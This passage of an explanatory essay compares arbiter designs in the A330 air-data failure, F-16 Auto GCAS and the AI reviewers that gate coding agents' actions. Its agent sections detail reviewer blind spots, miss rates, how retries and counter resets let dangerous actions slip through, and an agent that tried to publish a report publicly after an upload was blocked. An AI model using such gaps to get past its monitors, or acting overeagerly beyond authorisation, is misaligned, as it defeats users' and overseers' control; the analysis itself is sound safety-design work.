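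The pilots could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data from unit 1. But their display showed a fault in the other half of the unit, which measures position and orientation. They had no procedure for this situation and no reason to suspect that the flight controls were at risk.

### How rare the failure was

In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, the accident was the only known case in which this weakness caused a pitch-down. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" instead of "catastrophic" because it was very unlikely to cause the loss of the aircraft. Certification guidance allowed a hazardous failure no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, so the record was within the limit. The ATSB still considered the weakness a significant threat to the people on board.

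The fault in the unit was also rare, with three known cases in 128 million hours of operation. Two of the three involved the same unit. If all of the more than 8,000 units built had been equally likely to fail, the chance of two of the three failures being in the same one would be about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that this unit probably had a slight hardware weakness that made it more vulnerable to some unknown trigger.

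The earlier failure happened on the same aircraft in September 2006. False stall warnings continued for about half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path, until the crew switched the unit off. Maintenance staff realigned and tested the unit, found nothing wrong, and returned it to service. Excluding a unit for the rest of a flight does not protect the next flight. Passing a test after a restart is also weak evidence of a repair, because a unit with this fault worked normally after being switched off and on again.

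The ATSB thought the decision not to investigate further in 2006 was reasonable. Airlines' fault databases generally recorded the aircraft and the type of equipment, but not the individual unit. This made it hard to notice when a unit failed again months later, especially if it had been moved to another aircraft. Even so, the ATSB concluded that a better database would not have prevented the accident, because this unit's recorded faults were not frequent or unusual enough to attract attention.

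### The redesign

Airbus first responded with a procedure for pilots. Eight days after the accident, it told crews to switch off both halves of a unit if their display showed the kind of fault message the Qantas crew had seen. In December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same failure in a different unit. The crew followed the procedure and switched off the air data after 28 seconds, before any pitch-down.

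Qantas finished installing an interim version of the corrected software on its A330s in November 2009. According to the ATSB (2011), the new algorithm still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer uses a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. It has additional checks on whether the three sensors agree. It also monitors each sensor's readings for inconsistency or oscillation and excludes the unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem, so a sensor can be excluded even if each false reading is brief.

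The units' manufacturer also agreed to improve their built-in tests to make a unit more likely to detect this failure itself. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) includes the flight among several incidents that led to changes in training, software and hardware.

### Why designers wait before excluding a channel

Excluding unit 1 at its first bad angle-of-attack value would have prevented the Qantas accident. The recorder shows a spike almost two minutes before the first pitch-down, and the other two units worked normally throughout the flight. But Airbus told the ATSB that it had known since the early 1990s that such spikes could occur on many flights, though usually no more than a few at a time.

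Even very rare false alarms add up when the software checks so often. At 25 checks a second, a five-hour flight involves 450,000 checks of each sensor. If a healthy sensor disagreed with the others once in a million checks, and the software excluded it immediately, about 74% of flights would lose at least one healthy sensor.

Each of these false trips would also reduce redundancy. After the accident, Airbus reviewed how its software handled repeated spikes in other measurements and found more weaknesses. The ATSB did not consider them significant, but all of them applied when one of the three units was already unavailable. An arbiter that excluded units too readily would leave the aircraft one unit short more often.

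The sensor that disagrees with the others may also be the correct one. Airbus discovered this during an A340 test flight in December 1991, when the two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong and the software excluded the correct sensor on the other side. To prevent this, Airbus redesigned the algorithm and introduced the 1.2-second remembered value that failed on the Qantas flight. An immediate exclusion rule would have made the original problem worse, because even a very brief disagreement would have removed the correct sensor.

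The redesign introduced a new way for a fault to go undetected, which Airbus didn't identify in its safety assessment. Airbus considered an unwanted pitch-down that the pilots could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was two units giving false readings at once, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The failure analysis Airbus received from the unit's manufacturer did not mention repeated spikes from a single unit.

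The ATSB thinks that systematically checking how the algorithm responded to different inputs, especially when it switched modes, would probably have revealed the problem. It also lists simpler protections that could have prevented the pitch-downs or made them less severe. The computers could have limited how quickly each sensor's reading could change, rejected readings outside a plausible range, or compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB acknowledges that extra features add complexity and can introduce errors, so designers need a reason to include them.

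Changing the persistence limit would not have solved the problem. With a shorter limit, spikes briefer than the new limit would still have got through. A limit of more than 1.2 seconds would have been dangerous, because the remembered value would have expired before the computers excluded the faulty unit.

Ignoring a bad reading is much less disruptive than excluding the sensor, since the computers can briefly use another value and keep all three channels. The A330's algorithm was therefore right to ignore a bad reading immediately but wait before excluding the sensor. Its flaws were that it accepted the next reading without checking it and did not count how often it had ignored the same sensor.

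## A fighter jet system designed first to avoid false activations

The A330's computers pushed the nose down when the aircraft was in no danger. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used since 2014, deliberately takes control from the pilot. Its designers therefore had to make sure it would do this only when a crash was imminent. The primary controller is the pilot, the arbiter is the software that predicts a crash, and the fallback is an autopilot that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb.

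Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which can't help an unconscious pilot.

### From prediction to handback

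The software doesn't predict what the pilot will do next. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the autopilot took over now. The NASA manager of the test project outlined the method in a briefing (Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*):

1. The software simulates a recovery from the aircraft's present position, speed and attitude. After a short delay, the simulated aircraft rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs.
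2. It takes the terrain ahead from a digital map, divides it into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. This gives a side view of the ground.
3. It compares the simulated path with the side view, allowing for errors in both.
4. While the path clears the ground, the pilot keeps control. At the last moment when a recovery would still work, the autopilot takes over.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back.

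The system therefore takes over close to the edge of the recoverable region. In *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist describes a demonstration flight in the test aircraft. Two arrowheads usually appeared on the pilot's display five seconds before a takeover and moved together until their points touched. The roll then began more sharply than any pilot could command, and a voice said "You got it!" at the end of the recovery.

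The test team at first let the pilot override the autopilot at any time. But when a pilot moved the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds, the aircraft lost hundreds of extra feet of altitude. The engineers therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, or cancel the recovery with a switch or a firm push on the stick.

### Three requirements in order

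Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements, starting with the most important:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, and the system should activate only when it has to.
3. Prevent collisions. The system must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

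The first requirement covers failures like the A330's. In Skoog's version, the system may act only when its action is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.

The second and third requirements conflict because an earlier takeover leaves more room for error but also interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

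It makes sense to prioritize avoiding false activations because pilots can turn the system off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, report that so many ground warnings were false that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or switched off the equipment. Skoog, Prosser and Hook (2017), in *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, a NASA patent, make the same complaint about civilian warning systems. Users of coding agents can similarly turn off permission prompts that keep interrupting them.

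Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious version of the system prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off for 20% of their dangerous flying. Overall, it prevents about 79% of crashes. Suppose a version that waits longer prevents only 95% of crashes when it is on, but pilots leave it on for 99% of their dangerous flying. It prevents about 94% overall. The cost rule must therefore count the protection lost on later flights, as well as the interrupted manoeuvre, as harm from a false activation.

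The second requirement can't be the only goal, since a system that never activated would meet it perfectly. The evidence for ranking it so high also comes largely from warnings, which are easier to ignore than a 5g pull-up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. It found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted it. But interviews with test pilots can't establish how many false activations an ordinary squadron pilot would tolerate before switching the system off.

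Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust Auto GCAS too much. A pilot who believes it will always prevent a crash may fly more aggressively, and the arrowheads make this easier by showing how close the next takeover is.

### Finding the limit in flight

Whether a takeover is a nuisance depends on the pilot's opinion, so the engineers measured that opinion in flight. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they began to feel uncomfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers identify when a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

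The engineers expressed the limit as a time because the same height can leave a pilot very different amounts of time to react. At 500 feet above the ground, an aircraft descending at 900 feet a second has about half a second before impact, while one descending at 50 feet a second has ten. Skoog uses "available reaction time", which is how long the pilot can wait before it is too late to start a recovery.

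In 1998, a US and Swedish team flew 29 flights with more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and mountainsides. *Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that, in extensive testing, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. The plan for later tests was to start with at least four seconds of available reaction time and reduce it to three, two and then 1.5, stopping when the crew reached their comfort threshold.

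According to Skoog, the research aircraft had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots by 2009. The testing that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures, according to Airman Magazine.

The tests identified a short period when a takeover is late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to work. Lyons and colleagues call the length of this period the "nuisance budget". The period starts when pilots would no longer consider a recovery too early and ends at the last moment when the strongest possible recovery would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the system takes over, so a takeover is good evidence that the pilot is in trouble. SOTER's early switches are much weaker evidence of a faulty controller, because a sound controller can easily cause them.

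The recovery also has to be aggressive, because a gentle pull-up has to start earlier, and a pilot who could have waited longer and pulled harder will see it as unnecessary. On the demonstration flight, the test pilot flew about 200 feet above the desert at more than 500 knots, over power lines and around hills, without a nuisance activation.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave at a conference. NEWSru.co.il published his remarks on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*. Israel plans to install the system on its own F-16s. The US Air Force had predicted that the system would save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, according to Airman Magazine.

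The count comes from one of the system's developers, and counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened. In one case, an instructor watched a student's jet dive from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet and then recover. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the student had fainted and Auto GCAS had flown the recovery. The count also leaves out needless activations, so it can't show how well the system meets the second requirement.

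### Applying the limit to small aircraft

The US Navy is about to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. These are also combat jets that can pull up hard, which makes them an easier case than light civilian aircraft.

Lyons and colleagues argue that the timing limit is the same for all aircraft, because their differences affect only how hard each can manoeuvre. But the autopilot may not be able to manoeuvre as hard as the pilot. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a 2024 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki note that certified autopilots generally pull less than 2g. Military experience suggested that the system should pull about as hard as a pilot would.

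As an illustration, suppose a light aircraft is diving at 30° and 60 m/s, so it loses 30 m of height every second. If the pull-up follows part of a circle, the height it needs is roughly

*v*²(1 − cos 30°)/(*g*(*n* − 1)),

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.8 m/s² and *n* is the strength of the pull in g.

| Who pulls up | Strength | Height needed | Latest possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 3g | 25 m | (reference) |
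| Autopilot | 2g | 49 m | 0.8 s before the pilot's |
| Autopilot | 1.5g | 98 m | 2.5 s before the pilot's |

If the pilot normally pulls up 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, the 2g autopilot can wait for the pilot to act first, with 0.7 seconds to spare. The 1.5g autopilot must intervene one second before the pilot would have acted, so it would interrupt every dive of this kind.

Additional escape paths can win back some of this time. The NASA patent describes software that simulates several paths and warns when none of them still works. LeClair and colleagues report that with several paths, light aircraft may need much less g than engineers had thought. Their experimental system had few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours.

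NASA's software for light aircraft did worse in a larger study, where it would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of flights, especially near airports. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) worked out when the software would have taken over, using recorded position broadcasts from more than 8,000 flights, covering over 3,000 hours. They also found that it provided 98.5% protection in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, so the problem was needless takeovers rather than a failure to prevent crashes.

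At that rate, roughly 80,000 flights would have a needless takeover in every 100,000 hours of flying. LeClair and colleagues report 0.98 fatal accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours for US general aviation in 2019. Even if the system could prevent all of them, pilots would experience tens of thousands of false activations for each fatal accident prevented.

The timing limit relies on the assumption that a pilot about to reach the ground wants to avoid it, which is wrong near a runway. The F-16 test aircraft put the system on standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear. Many light aircraft, including the Cessna 172, have fixed landing gear, so their software needs another sign that the pilot intends to land. Hook and colleagues suppressed activations in zones around runways, but some still occurred when pilots touched down and took off again or practised emergency landings. Errors in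 the recorded elevation caused others, so the rate of false activations might be lower with an aircraft's own sensors.

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) expresses "timely and aggressive" as two conditions a computer can check. At its closest point to the ground, the aircraft must be exactly at the edge of a chosen safety margin. Until then, at least one control command must be at its limit.

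Their design calculates commands from the aircraft's height and how quickly that height is changing, without simulating a recovery path. It adjusts its settings for pitch, bank and airspeed. In simulations of an F-16, it avoided the ground in 849 of 850 runs with no nuisance activations. The runs all began in a dive, so they tested the timing of a recovery but not the software's ability to recognise a landing. The two conditions could apply to any aircraft, though the settings would need retuning.

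### Should repeated activations count?

Auto GCAS assesses each situation afresh and does not reduce the pilot's authority after an activation. On the demonstration flight, the aircraft crossed a peak at the edge of the protected height, and the system pulled it up slightly. Another peak just beyond caused a second activation about a second later. The pilot then continued the planned flight.

This is reasonable in a fighter because the fallback can only fly a brief recovery. It can't complete the mission or land, so nothing can replace the pilot for the rest of the flight. The pilot may also be incapacitated only briefly. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts the total incapacitation after fainting from high g at 28 seconds. In Lockheed Martin's account of one rescue, a student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

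If Auto GCAS returns control while the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft may dive again. The system can then activate again, but each recovery is another chance of failure, as with SOTER's takeovers.

Repeated activations should count for more when the aircraft has a better fallback. LeClair and colleagues note that some light aircraft already have certified emergency systems that can land them automatically. In such an aircraft, two activations with no sign of pilot response between them could justify leaving the autopilot in charge. Among the options for ending a recovery, LeClair and colleagues list keeping the autopilot on until the pilot disengages it. This is a mild form of latching, since the autopilot stays on if the pilot is unconscious but an alert pilot can easily regain control.

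The cause of the activations also matters when judging the pilot. If two neighbouring peaks each trigger an activation, the two activations should count as one event. Hook and colleagues found repeated activations around a runway where the system had failed to suppress them, and these are evidence against the arbiter rather than the pilot.

A pilot who triggers the system on many flights over different terrain may be relying on it to prevent crashes. The Air Force could address this with a review and retraining on the ground. If the software instead reduced the pilot's authority in the air, it would interfere with later flights even when the pilot was flying safely.

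## Coding agents that are stopped after repeated denials

After Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 clear of the ground, it gives control back to the pilot, because nobody else can finish the flight. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and contacts other computers to complete a programming task. The user who set the task can usually take over from the agent, either by approving its actions one at a time or by doing the work by hand.

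Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can send riskier actions to a second AI model for review instead of asking the user. Anthropic calls this auto mode and OpenAI calls it Auto-review. The agent is the primary controller, the reviewing model is the arbiter, and each denial is an override. After repeated denials, both products stop the agent from working alone, and the user, as the fallback, decides what happens next.

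### Approval fatigue

Both companies introduced reviewers because users had largely stopped reading permission prompts. Users approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code asked them to approve a whole plan.

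This loss of attention as prompts accumulate is usually called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the user's files.

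Many users avoid permission prompts by disabling the protection, as some pilots did with ground warnings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

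Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app, Auto-review is off until the user turns it on in the settings.

### What each reviewer sees

Neither reviewer checks every action. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most of those in its working folder without review, and sends most other actions, including shell commands that change something, to a model called the classifier. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and usually cuts off the network. Only requests to go beyond the sandbox reach the reviewer. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to review.

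Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests it is about to send. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at judging a test set of overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

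The Codex reviewer is also an agent, but has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the coding agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It doesn't see the coding agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

Claude Code's classifier doesn't see command results, so if the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing results by running a common review procedure on nine models. Even when the user's request stated exactly which jobs the agent could touch, reviewers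 missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without command results and 4% with them.

When requests didn't state those limits, seeing command results didn't reduce the reviewers' misses overall. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague helps only if the reviewer also knows that colleagues' jobs are off limits. The reviewers saw no hostile text in these tests, so the tests don't measure the danger that Anthropic's design guards against.

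### Why the agent may try again

A denial normally blocks one action and lets the agent continue. Both companies instruct the agent to look for a safer method rather than work around the block. Codex also passes on the reviewer's reasons and instructs the agent to stop and ask the user if it can't find a materially safer method. Recent versions of Claude Code usually return only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action, which helps the agent less in finding a safer method.

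Letting the agent continue after a block makes false blocks tolerable, because each one then usually requires one retry. If every block ended the session, a sound agent would have only about a 2% chance of getting through 1,000 reviewed actions at the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured. Inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of its denials. In the snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

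However, looking for another route can also cause problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a denial. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

Every retry also gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent. An agent that makes up to three dangerous attempts will get one approved 43% of the time, and one that makes up to ten will succeed 84% of the time. A limit on denials reduces the number of attempts. Anthropic describes its limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. Trębacz and colleagues stop a run after repeated denials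 partly to discourage attempts to game the reviewer.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies have published error rates from their own tests.

| Measure | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
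| Attacks or data theft missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate rises to 9.8% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious.

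The two columns come from different tests, so they can't be used to judge which reviewer is better. The 0.9% figure is also based on counting the user's approval as correct, though a tired user may have approved something that deserved a denial. Anthropic's 17% amounts to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which reduces false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

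Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode directly with Codex's Auto-review on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Much of the gap came from the underlying models. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models, which left auto mode few attacks to stop, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's. Auto-review and its sandbox therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

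*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate for auto mode, 81%, in a stress test of ambiguous requests. The paper says that this workload differs from Anthropic's and that the result does not contradict Anthropic's figures. Yang and colleagues later compared several products on similar requests. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of the actions that went too far and blocked 37% of the acceptable ones. For Codex, the figures were 93% and 10%.

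Most of these misses involved limits that the user never stated. When the researchers added the limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, misses fell to 8% for Claude Code and 20–26% for Codex. False blocks fell to 2% and 3%.

These rates also determine how strongly a denial indicates that an action was overeager. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier is about 200 times as likely to block an overeager action as an acceptable one (83% against 0.4%). For ambiguous requests, the ratio is about 1.25 for Claude Code and 0.7 for Codex, so a denial is almost no evidence either way. When the request states the limits, the ratio is nearly 50 for Claude Code. Both products use the same count for every task, even though three denials can be strong evidence on one task and worthless on another.

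### Three ways to count denials

The two products share one limit and differ on the other.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on consecutive denials | 3 | 3 |
| Second limit | 20 in total | 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Period covered | The session | One turn |
| What happens at the limit | Auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again | The turn ends with a warning |
| What restores authority | The user approves the action in the prompt | The user starts another turn |

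A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message from the user. In both products, any action that passes review resets the consecutive count to zero. Claude Code's total count resets only when it reaches 20. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says users can't change either threshold. A denial doesn't count if the classifier never reached a verdict because a separate safety check refused its request.

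The consecutive limit catches an agent that is stuck on one forbidden goal. Like any count of consecutive failures, it misses intermittent failures, so each product needs a second limit. If every other action is denied, starting with the first, Codex ends the turn at the 19th review and Claude Code pauses at the 39th.

The second limits differ more when denials are less frequent. Codex uses a rolling window that counts all denials in the last 50 reviews equally. If an agent is denied at its first review and every fifth review after that, it reaches the limit of ten denials at the 46th review. If it is denied at every sixth review instead, the window never holds more than nine denials, so the agent can continue indefinitely. In Claude Code, an agent denied at every sixth review reaches the limit of 20 denials at the 115th review.

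Successes never reduce Claude Code's total count of denials, so even a sound agent will reach the limit in a long enough session. A rolling window, by contrast, tolerates a low, steady rate of denials.

### How soon a sound agent trips

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that is working properly will be blocked 20 times in about 5,000 reviewed actions. Few sessions should get near that number. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, saw at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions. When a session is long enough to reach the limit, the pause is more an occasional check-in with the user than evidence of a fault.

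The probability of three false blocks in a row depends on whether the blocks are independent. If they are, it is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. But an agent that retries usually submits something similar, so blocks can share a cause, as flags do. If the reviewer wrongly blocks each retry half the time, the probability is 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. The consecutive limit would then cause false trips about five times as often as the total limit.

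*Shall We Approve?* (2026) offers evidence that reviewers make the same errors on similar requests. It paired dangerous commands with safe ones that used the same wording but ran a harmless tool. Reviewers that relied on the text blocked both. An agent that rewords a safe command without changing how it looks to the reviewer may therefore be wrongly blocked again.

The next table returns to independent denials and shows how each limit responds as they become more frequent.

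| Share of reviews denied | Average reviews until 3 denials in a row | Chance of 10 denials in a given 50-review window | Average reviews until 20 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 million | Near zero | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,110 | 2.5% | 200 |
| 20% | 155 | 56% | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 96% | 67 |

OpenAI's snapshot had a denial rate of about 1%, at which the rolling window would almost never trip. It would be far more likely to trip at 30%. Rates around 10% are less clear-cut, because a long turn contains many overlapping windows, and the chance that at least one trips is higher than the 2.5% chance for a single window.

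A hard task can put an agent that has done nothing wrong in the lower rows of the table. Yang and colleagues measured a 37% false-block rate for Claude Code on ambiguous requests. At that rate, such an agent would get three blocks in a row about once in every 30 reviewed actions, even if the blocks were independent.

Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. In those cases, the blocks are evidence against the arbiter, as the false activations around runways were in the ground-collision study. An administrator can fix the problem by listing the company's trusted code repositories and services. OpenAI similarly advises users who see too many reviews of routine actions to adjust the sandbox first.

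### Getting authority back

Claude Code's auto mode stays paused until the user approves the prompted action, and that one approval restores its full authority. If three blocks in a row caused the pause, the total number of blocks keeps its current value. If the total caused the pause, the agent can be blocked another 20 times before the total triggers the next one.

One approval is weak evidence that the agent is fit to continue, because it shows at most that the user wanted that action. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If users approved this prompt as often as they approve others, they would end 97% of pauses the first time they were asked.

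Codex offers a narrower option, letting the user pick one action from a list of recent denials and approve it for a single retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions or restore the agent's authority in general. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. However, both limits apply only within a turn, and any new message from the user starts a new turn. Even if the user only types "carry on", earlier denials no longer count toward the limits.

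OpenAI calls its rule a circuit breaker, after a common pattern in software. Suppose an online shop sends each payment to a bank's server. If the server breaks down, the shop can waste time on requests that will fail, and the extra traffic can slow the server's recovery. A circuit breaker sits between them and has three states:

1. **Closed.** Requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
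2. **Open.** Once the failures reach a limit, the breaker rejects every request immediately, without contacting the server.
3. **Half-open.** After a set wait, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If one fails, it opens again and the wait restarts.

The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. The half-open state lets the breaker test whether the server has recovered without sending it all the traffic at once.

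Codex's circuit breaker opens when it ends the turn and is fully closed again when the next turn starts, with no trial period. Claude Code's prompt looks a little more like a trial because it concerns a single action, but the user's approval closes the breaker whether or not the agent's next actions pass review.

Codex could add a half-open state that ends the new turn if the reviewer denies any of the agent's first ten actions. If denials were independent, a sound agent would fail this trial about 9% of the time, given OpenAI's false-block rate of 0.9%. An agent whose actions the reviewer denied 30% of the time would fail it about 97% of the time.

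The trial would be less reliable for an agent than for a server, though, because an agent chooses which actions to submit, while the server's payments are chosen by the shop. Even with no intent to deceive, an agent could pass ten reviews with harmless requests if the problematic part of the task came later. A stricter trial would count only actions similar to those the reviewer had denied.

### Runs with nobody watching

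Developers also run Claude Code unattended, for example overnight or as a step in an automatic build, when there may be nobody to answer a prompt. When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code terminated an unattended run that reached either limit. By September 2026, according to the documentation, the agent instead kept working without running the blocked action.

Under the newer rule, reaching the denial limits no longer demotes the agent in an unattended run. Each denial is only an override, as in SOTER.

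There are good reasons not to stop the agent. A long run can reach 20 false blocks even if the agent is sound, and stopping it throws away hours of work when nobody is there to restart the run. Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration may also leave the database in a worse state than finishing the migration or never starting it.

But the change also removes the cap on attempts. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, an agent that kept trying dangerous actions would get at least one past the reviewer within 20 attempts about 98% of the time. The old rule would have ended the run after three consecutive blocks. The actual risk is lower if the reviewer keeps rejecting similar attempts for the same correct reason, and higher if the agent learns from each denial.

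A designer could choose a response between the two. Claude Code already has a mode that limits the agent to read-only or pre-approved actions and never asks for permission to do more. Switching an unattended run to that mode when it reached a limit would let the agent finish routine work, such as running tests, but not retry the denied action. After a false trip, the switch would disrupt the run very little if the remaining work was routine, but nearly as much as termination if it wasn't.

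### Is a person the better fallback?

When auto mode pauses, the user decides whether to allow an action the classifier has just blocked. This makes the agent safer only if the user's judgment is better than the classifier's, or adds something to it.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

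| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a human check after every automatic approval would have helped very little. They also approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, or 85%. If users responded to a pause in the same way, they would usually approve dangerous actions that had been blocked. This is less of a risk with Codex's single retry, because the reviewer checks the action again after the user approves it.

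The testers also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A fallback that rarely prompts the user should therefore get more careful answers, but 17% is still a poor result.

The study probably underestimates how well users can review commands after a pause. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and the dangerous command appeared among routine prompts. A pause comes after several blocks, which gives the user a reason to look closely. The comparison also scored only dangerous commands, so interpreting the result requires false-block rates from other tests.

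Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

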